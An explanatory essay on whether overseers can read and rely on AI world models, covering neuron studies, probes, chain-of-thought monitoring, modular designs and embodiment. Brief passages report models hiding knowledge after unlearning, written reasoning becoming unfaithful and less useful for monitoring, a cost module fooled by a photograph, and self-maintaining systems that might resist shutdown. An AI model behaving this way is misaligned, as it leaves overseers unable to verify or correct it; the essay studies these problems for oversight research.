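In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron activated on questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about who wrote the Gospel of John, and in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once only about 1% of the time or less. Facts were usually spread across many neurons,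 but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

A person may understand each neuron without understanding the whole network. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to explain concisely. In the model they tested for sparsity, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of certain neurons on each token (a word or piece of one) raised the prediction loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured what share of these neurons 23 other models needed to stay within the same increase in loss. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. OIST's claim that language models become more opaque as they grow is therefore partly right. A larger model's neurons may be just as easy to understand individually,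 but a person has to follow many more of them at once.

It is also unclear how far these results extend to the most capable models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds favourably to the neuron studies but notes that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques work on laboratories' private architectures.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested practical uses of neurons. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. They also helped show how most of the "unlearning" methods tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. An overseer who judged from the model's answers alone might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

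Individual neurons looked much less promising in robots. When Ahmed and colleagues tested the controller OpenVLA, no single neuron met their standard for identifying a physical state or decision. The tests were too different for a direct comparison, but language models have a practical advantage. They output words, so researchers can often translate a neuron's contribution into words, while a contribution to the angle of an elbow has no ready-made label. Translating neurons' contributions into words also worked on the robot controller π0, because that controller had inherited a vocabulary from a language model.

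### Accurate predictions, wrong physics

A network can make excellent predictions without the world model that an overseer expects. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on the simulated orbits of planets. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further on a small number of examples to see whether it would apply Newton's law of gravity, according to which the force between a planet and its sun is

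F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

The model did not learn Newtonian physics. When the researchers gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from many solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its answers, but got a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out both the distance and one of the masses. An overseer who assumed that such an accurate predictor must contain Newtonian physics would have been wrong.

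Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. They assigned each board position a random label, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same answer to different move sequences that led to the same board. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored about 0.70, no better than an untrained version, which scored 0.71. When the researchers trained another type of network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. It seemed to have learned little about the board beyond what its original task required.

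This is consistent with the earlier success in reading Othello boards. A probe tests whether the board is present in the network's activity, while Vafa's method tests whether the network relies on the board when it learns something new. An overseer could read the board correctly and still wrongly predict how the network would behave on another task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit result to the network's design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu's team used continuous coordinates and added noise to the positions during training, so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see.

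When the network could use 100 past positions, it represented the shape of the orbit's ellipse, which linear probes recovered with an R² of about 0.998. When it could use only two, it represented the gravitational force, with an R² of about 0.999. In each case, probes could still decode the other set of quantities with an R² of about 0.9. The network that used 100 positions made better predictions but had the less Newtonian model. The researchers used only probes and didn't intervene on either representation, but the result still poses a problem for the first premise, because a setting inside the network largely determined which description of the same planets was clearest.

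Learning by acting doesn't prevent this problem. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested systems that controlled simple simulated bodies, such as a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. They asked whether a network's internal prediction of the future matched its internal state once that future arrived:

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H)

Here, z_H is the state the network computes from what it has observed after H steps, and ẑ_H is the state it predicted at the start, given the same actions. A perfect model would score 1 at every H.

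Two of the systems had learned from rewards for their own actions and could do their tasks well while predicting poorly. When the researchers made one of them plan using only its predictions, the versions trained on images did much worse on the pendulum and cart tasks. Other parts of the network had been compensating for the inaccurate predictions. In a separate test, the researchers added noise to a perfect model's predictions, and probes for the current state still scored 1. An overseer who checked only whether the network encoded the pole's position would have missed the prediction errors.

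### What can an overseer predict without a body?

An overseer can look at a robot's joints, motors and sensors and guess what its network needs to represent. The same method reveals very little about a language model. Its input and output are tokens, so an overseer might predict that it represents spelling and word order, but would not predict that it represents a map of the world or an Othello board.

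For a language model with no body, predictions about its world model have to come from its training text. People write about places, moods, tools and each other, so representing these things should help a network predict their writing. Their language also reflects the fact that they have bodies. Even if Lakoff and Johnson are right that "up" gets its meaning from standing upright, a language model can learn from millions of sentences that prices rise and spirits sink. It could therefore acquire a human-like concept without a human body. This weakens the case for the second premise, because a human-like body would then be only one way to get human-like content.

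The training text is an imperfect guide to what a language model represents. The studies of human ratings suggest that an overseer can expect the model to have information about emotions and the senses, but can't expect it to use that information when a person would. The Othello results suggest also looking closely at the task, because "the network represents whatever it needs to find the legal moves" would have been a better prediction than "the network represents the board".

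### Do all networks end up with the same model?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations grow more alike, even if one network learns from text and another from images, because both kinds of data reflect the same world. If this is also true of robots, the body should matter less as their networks improve. What overseers learned from inspecting one large network would then help them inspect the next.

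Newer evidence supports a more limited claim. Chlapanis and colleagues found that the answers of language models from different companies resembled each other much more than they resembled people's. An overseer who wants to know which properties one model will associate with "justice" may therefore do better to ask another model than a person. But the models probably learned from much of the same text, which the researchers think may partly explain the similarity. If every capable learner arrived at the same representations, the models' answers should also have been closer to people's.

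Xu's results also suggest that the input matters, because the models trained on pictures answered more like people mainly where sight was relevant. This could also be read as convergence, since a network with more kinds of data should get closer to the truth. Neither study directly refutes Huh's claim, because both compared answers rather than internal activity, and the Gemma features showed that a network can contain information that its answers don't express.

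The orbit experiments challenge the hypothesis more directly, because Liu and colleagues looked inside the networks. Two small networks trained on the same orbits both made good predictions but ended up with different descriptions of the orbits, so accuracy alone didn't lead them to the same one. The hypothesis, however, is about large networks. Convergence seems most plausible for things like the layout of space, where many kinds of data reflect the same structure, and least plausible for experiences that some learners never have.

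### Reasoning in words

Unlike most robots, many current language models write out their reasoning in intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can read these steps without a probe or any other access to the network's activity.

In one run, the robot lost sight of its penguin, and GPT-5.1 wrote in its notes that it could see the penguin near a red cabinet. Anyone reading this could tell that it had switched to a different toy in the background, which would have been much harder to work out from the robot's movements alone. But Spinelli and Martins couldn't tell from the notes whether GPT-5.1 had failed to understand that the first penguin couldn't have moved so far, or had chosen a new target.

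Written reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect what produced the answer. A model may leave out something that influenced it, or do the important reasoning internally and write very little. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

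Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team is putting more effort into monitoring models' internal activity. If written reasoning continues to become less informative, language models will lose some of their advantage over robots, and people's ability to read the models' neurons and features will matter more. The advantage never depended on lacking a body, though, since GPT-5.1 kept writing notes while it was controlling one.

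## Would a readable world model tell overseers what they need to know?

The fourth premise of the hypothesis is that what overseers can decode covers what they need to know. For most decisions about an AI system, they need to know what it is trying to do, and even a fully readable world model may not reveal that. GPT-5.1's notes showed both where it had placed the penguin and what it meant to do next, but a world model contains only the first kind of information.

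### Two robots in one kitchen

Suppose two robots each have to carry a pan of boiling water from the stove to the sink while a cook works nearby. They have the same accurate world model. The direct route takes 4 seconds and has a 5% chance of splashing the cook. The route around the table takes 9 seconds and has a 0.1% chance. Each robot takes the route with the lower cost,

cost = t + cp

where t is the time in seconds, p is the chance of a splash, and c is the number of seconds of delay that the robot treats as equally bad as a splash. The first robot has c = 1,000, so the direct route costs 54 and the longer one costs 10. The second has c = 4, so the routes cost 4.2 and about 9. The first robot goes around the table, and the second brushes past the cook.

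An overseer who decoded both world models would find the same 5% in each. That would help by showing that the second robot's model already includes the danger, so more data about splashes wouldn't fix the problem. But it wouldn't show how little weight the robot gives a splash. Watching the robot wouldn't reveal much more, since it would take the direct route for any c below about 102. Richens and colleagues could recover an agent's world model from its choices, but only because the overseer set the goals.

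Editing the model would help more. If the overseer gradually lowered the first robot's estimate of the danger on the direct route, the robot would switch to that route when the estimate reached 0.6%, which implies that c is 1,000. The second robot would keep to the direct route even if the overseer raised its estimate to 100%. Overseers can therefore measure a system's preferences by editing its beliefs. This only works if the overseer thinks to test for splashes and the robot behaves the same way in the test as it would in the kitchen.

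Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, separated knowledge and aims in trained agents. One simulated agent could fetch food, while its partner was stuck at the other end of a corridor. Both steadily lost energy. The first agent earned rewards for keeping its own energy near a set point, and could eat the food or carry it to its partner. In some versions it received information about the partner's energy. In others, the partner's need also counted towards its own, at half weight:

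D = D_self + 0.5 D_partner

Each D measures how far an agent's energy is from the set point, and the agent earns rewards by reducing the total. The table shows how long the pair lasted on average over 20 runs of each version. The ranges cover two ways of supplying the information.

| Information about the partner's need | Partner's need counts in the reward | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 342–356 |
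| No | Yes | 2,147 |
| Yes | Yes | 2,625–2,812 |

The agent that had information about its partner's need, but no reason to use it, let the partner run out of energy. The other agent had a reason to help but couldn't tell when help was needed. It handed over food indiscriminately, and that pair survived about six times as long as the first. An overseer who relied on whether the network represented the partner's need to predict whether the agent would help would have been wrong about both agents.

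### Replacing the aims

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that tools for reading and editing a very capable AI's world model would be enough to make it safe, even if overseers could not read or edit its plans or values. Overseers could find a concept they care about in the world model and train the system to pursue it. Or they could discard everything except the world model and add a new decision-maker. In the kitchen example, they would keep the second robot's world model and attach a c of 1,000, without finding out that the old value was 4.

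This is a good answer to the kitchen example, but it requires a world model that people can separate from the rest of the system. The author expects capable systems to have one because a planner can't predict which facts will matter. For example, a system that argues with someone while playing chess against them should notice that the argument is distracting its opponent. The author also expects the model to have a consistent format, since many parts of the system have to read it. Researchers could then work out the format once instead of decoding concepts one at a time. The concepts should be familiar if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right. It holds that some ways of summarising the world are more natural than others and that different learners will converge on them, and like the other arguments, it doesn't require the system to have a body.

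The author acknowledges that the evidence for a single, separate model is mixed. When researchers edited a language model's stored facts to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being there but didn't mention it when the subject was Rome. If the model used a single shared record, the edit should have changed both answers. The author suspects that a unified model becomes useful only in more capable systems. If so, the networks in the experiment are little guide to whether the strategy will work. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, also point out that developers now build world models on substantially different computational foundations. Each design could still have a consistent format, but overseers might have to work out a new format for each one.

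The author is also less sure about reading the scenarios a system imagines than about reading its stored concepts, because the scenarios might draw on habits and instincts that have no consistent format. In the kitchen, an overseer might easily find the fact that boiling water burns, but have more trouble following the robot as it considers squeezing past the cook.

Readers of the essay also raised the problem that a model can divide up the same world in many ways and may contain several rough matches for a human concept. An overseer looking for "the cook's safety" might find "distance from the cook" and "complaints from the cook", and a robot that tried to minimize complaints might learn to avoid cooks who complain. One commenter was very optimistic about finding chairs in a world model but very pessimistic about finding human values. The author conceded that "human values" may be too muddled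 to find, but expected that targets such as doing what a person means would be more definite.

A body might make it harder to separate a system's knowledge from its aims. According to *Shared worlds, shared minds*, an organism's model of the world includes what is good or bad for the organism, so it can't be combined with just any aim. If robots learn such models, overseers will have trouble replacing the aims without disturbing the knowledge. But the model might then also reveal something about the aims. A robot trained only on work where splashes didn't matter would be unlikely to learn to represent them, so the lack of a variable for splashes could be a sign that the robot ignores them. This sign would be less reliable for a controller built on a pretrained model, which can represent splashes because people write about them and still give them no weight.

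*Research Agenda*, a later proposal, would avoid aims altogether by building a world model with no agent attached. The plan is to search for the shortest description of a large and varied set of data, measured in a language people already understand, such as Python. An ordinary neural network would do badly because the description would have to list every parameter. People could then study the result as they would a very large program. *Research Agenda* cites human thought as evidence that this is possible, since people understand complicated things by breaking them into simpler parts. However, it offers only preliminary ideas about how to divide the data into suitable sets, which is one of the main steps. If the plan works, it will produce an unusually readable world model that has never had a body.

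### Separate modules and separate models

Engineers could also keep knowledge and aims apart from the start. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a design with six modules by LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2022) gives each module a job. Perception estimates the current state, the world model predicts future states, a cost module computes their "discomfort", and an actor looks for the actions that keep discomfort low. A short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for each task. LeCun (2023) calls this approach "objective-driven AI". In simplified form, the actor chooses its actions to minimise

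Σₜ C(sₜ), where sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

Here, sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the action, Pred is the world model and C is the cost module.

An overseer of such a system would know where to look for its aims, which is an advantage over a single large network. But the labelled modules may still be hard to read, since Pred and C could themselves be large networks. The cost module also depends on the other modules, because it can't count a splash on a cook if the perception module has missed her. The configurator may adjust both the world model and the cost for a new task, so overseers might have to repeat their inspection. Even a readable cost may be a bad one. If C judged the cook's comfort from how relaxed her face looked, the robot could reduce its cost by putting a photograph of a relaxed cook in front of its camera.

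LeCun, whose company AMI has reportedly raised $1 billion to build world models, bases his case for them more on the senses than on the body. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that a child learns more by watching the world than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. Watching requires only a camera, and the models' modules could also control software.

Guaranteed safe AI, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, doesn't require overseers to read the AI's own world model. Instead, a separate mathematical world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to that model. People would still need to be able to audit the separate model, because the proof is only as reliable as the model.

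For the kitchen, the specification might cap the chance of splashing the cook at 0.1%. Suppose a verifier proves that this limit is met, but the world model's estimate of the chance could be wrong by up to 2 percentage points. The proof then guarantees only that the true chance is at most 2.1%. If the model leaves out the cook's toddler, the proof guarantees nothing about the toddler, even if every step is correct.

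This proposal doesn't need a learner with a body either. A model of a physical robot has to describe the robot's body, including worn tendons and slack joints, but engineers could write that description from measurements. Data from the robot's own movements would help them check it. They would still have to write a specification for harms much less definite than a splash, such as manipulating someone.

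### Would bodily needs restrain an AI system?

Another argument for embodiment is about what an AI would do rather than how easily people could read it. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes external embodiment, which is interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, which is continuous tracking of one's own internal state, including hunger, temperature and fatigue in people. The team published its argument in the journal *Neuron* in April 2026. In *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026), Kadambi says that today's AI systems have "no built-in costs or disincentives", whereas the need to stay alive constrains what animals do.

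Marco Iacoboni, a senior author of the paper, makes the strongest version of the claim in UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body.’* He says that an AI without internal penalties has "no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors, resist manipulation or behave consistently". The researchers suggest giving AI systems persistent signals of things like uncertainty, confidence and processing load, which would influence the systems' behavior. They don't think the signals have to copy human biology.

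Their own test measures perception, not restraint. They showed AI models a pattern of dots marking the joints of a human figure, which even newborn babies can recognise. Gemini 2.0 described it as a constellation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, but when they rotated the picture by 20 degrees, every model they tried failed, including the latest available in October 2025. This is evidence of a weakness in perception, but it doesn't show that lacking a body caused the weakness. Gemini improved on the upright figure without getting a body.

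Kadambi and colleagues cite the food-sharing experiment as evidence about behaviour, but it supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Every agent had an internal state to maintain, including those that let their partners run out of energy, so having needs of their own wasn't enough to make them share. They shared only when the researchers made the partner's need count as well, and a reward for sharing could presumably be added to a system without a simulated metabolism. People also have bodies, yet they are often overconfident and easy to manipulate.

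Internal needs could create a new aim for overseers to worry about. Kadambi and colleagues propose tests in which a system must keep its energy or temperature stable by resting or finding "food", even when this conflicts with its assigned task. A system that did well on these tests would be better at looking after itself, but might also have a reason to resist being switched off.

None of this shows that internal embodiment makes a network easier to inspect. An energy level stored as a single number is easy to log because engineers put it there, as they did with the lengths in the iCub's body model. A confidence signal could be more useful to an overseer, who could compare it with how often the system is right and change it to see whether the system becomes more cautious.

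Yoshida and Man did find one way similar bodies help an agent read another's state. In the experiment in the table, the first agent saw its partner's energy only indirectly, through an outward "expression" of five numbers that the same fixed function produced in both agents. It learned to interpret its partner's expression by learning how its own expression related to its own energy. In the version with both information and a shared need, training this ability more than doubled how long the pair survived. But this method works only if both agents express their states in the same way. A human overseer couldn't use it on a robot unless engineers had designed the robot's expressions to match a person's, and even then the overseer would learn only what the robot displayed.

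### Law, money and persuasion

Handing over a banknote can be a payment, a gift, a loan or a bribe, and the movement is the same in each case. A robot with hands could learn how thin the paper is and how to grip it, but to tell which of these it was seeing, it would have to know what the two people had agreed, what they owed each other and what the law allowed. Similarly, it couldn't tell whether a cup was stolen or borrowed by handling it.

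A body could help more with recognising other people's intentions, at least the simple ones. *Shared worlds, shared minds* describes how infants communicate through gaze, gesture and turn-taking before they can talk, and how language builds on this. A robot that had learned to take turns handing over objects might recognise whether someone was offering a cup or only moving it. Some brain areas are active both when people act and when they watch someone else act. Kadambi and colleagues suggest this may help people understand each other's intentions. This evidence needs some caution, because the popular press and others have over-interpreted such "mirror" systems, as *The body in language, the language beyond the body* points out. Other brain regions matter too.

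The same paper treats embodiment as a matter of degree and connects it with a "tower of abstraction", which seems a sensible way to think about what a body can ground. Reaching for a cup would be near the bottom of the tower, and promising to pay for it much higher. Persuasion spans several levels. A robot could see a listener lean in, hesitate and nod, but whether the speaker was advising or manipulating the listener depends on what the speaker knew and was trying to achieve.

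This limits how far embodied learning could support the fourth premise. Even if it made representations of cups and forces easy to find in a network, an overseer might care more about deception, consent or fraud. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about all three. A robot could learn about them from text too, but then its body would not be what made those concepts predictable.

### What assurance requires

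In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging whether a world model is fit for safety-critical use. Some benchmarks for generated video measure how good it looks but not whether it obeys physical laws. Newer ones test physical understanding, but a high score can still hide weaknesses.

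A world model's errors can also go unnoticed when a system is tested in that same model. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a world model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in it may learn to drive too fast and still pass a test there. Reading the car's network might reveal the low risk estimate, but the overseer would need measurements from a wet road to know that it was wrong. The brief therefore recommends field tests, incident reports, and evaluators who are independent of the developer and don't let it choose the test conditions. It also recommends basing safeguards on where people use a system rather than on the type of model it contains.

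Even an accurate world model may not contain the information needed to justify a safety claim. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) distinguishes prediction from assurance, which means building justified confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe in its intended setting. Assurance requires knowing what the system assumes about its surroundings, how uncertain it is, what it is allowed to do, and the conditions under which the safety claim holds. According to Zou, this information often lies outside the world model. For example, engineers may approve a car on the assumption that its cameras can see a certain distance. In fog, the car has to detect that the assumption no longer holds and determine how that affects safe driving. An overseer who used a probe to recover the positions of nearby cars still wouldn't know whether the car could do either.

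For physical systems, overseers also need records of what happened. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* lists the sensor readings, the software versions, the action the model proposed, the safety system's decision, the command sent to the motors, any human intervention, and the result. The records should cover near misses as well as accidents. A readable world model could add how the robot represented its surroundings at the time, which would help investigators tell whether an error came from a wrong representation or a bad choice of action. The world model would be less useful as a safeguard if it shared the robot's blind spots. In the article's example, a pallet blocks the camera that both the robot and its safety system rely on, so the safety system may confirm the robot's mistake. The robot's world model would show the same clear floor, so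 another sensor would help an overseer more than reading the model would.

Overseers today judge the most capable AI systems with much less information than a readable world model would provide. In October 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training.
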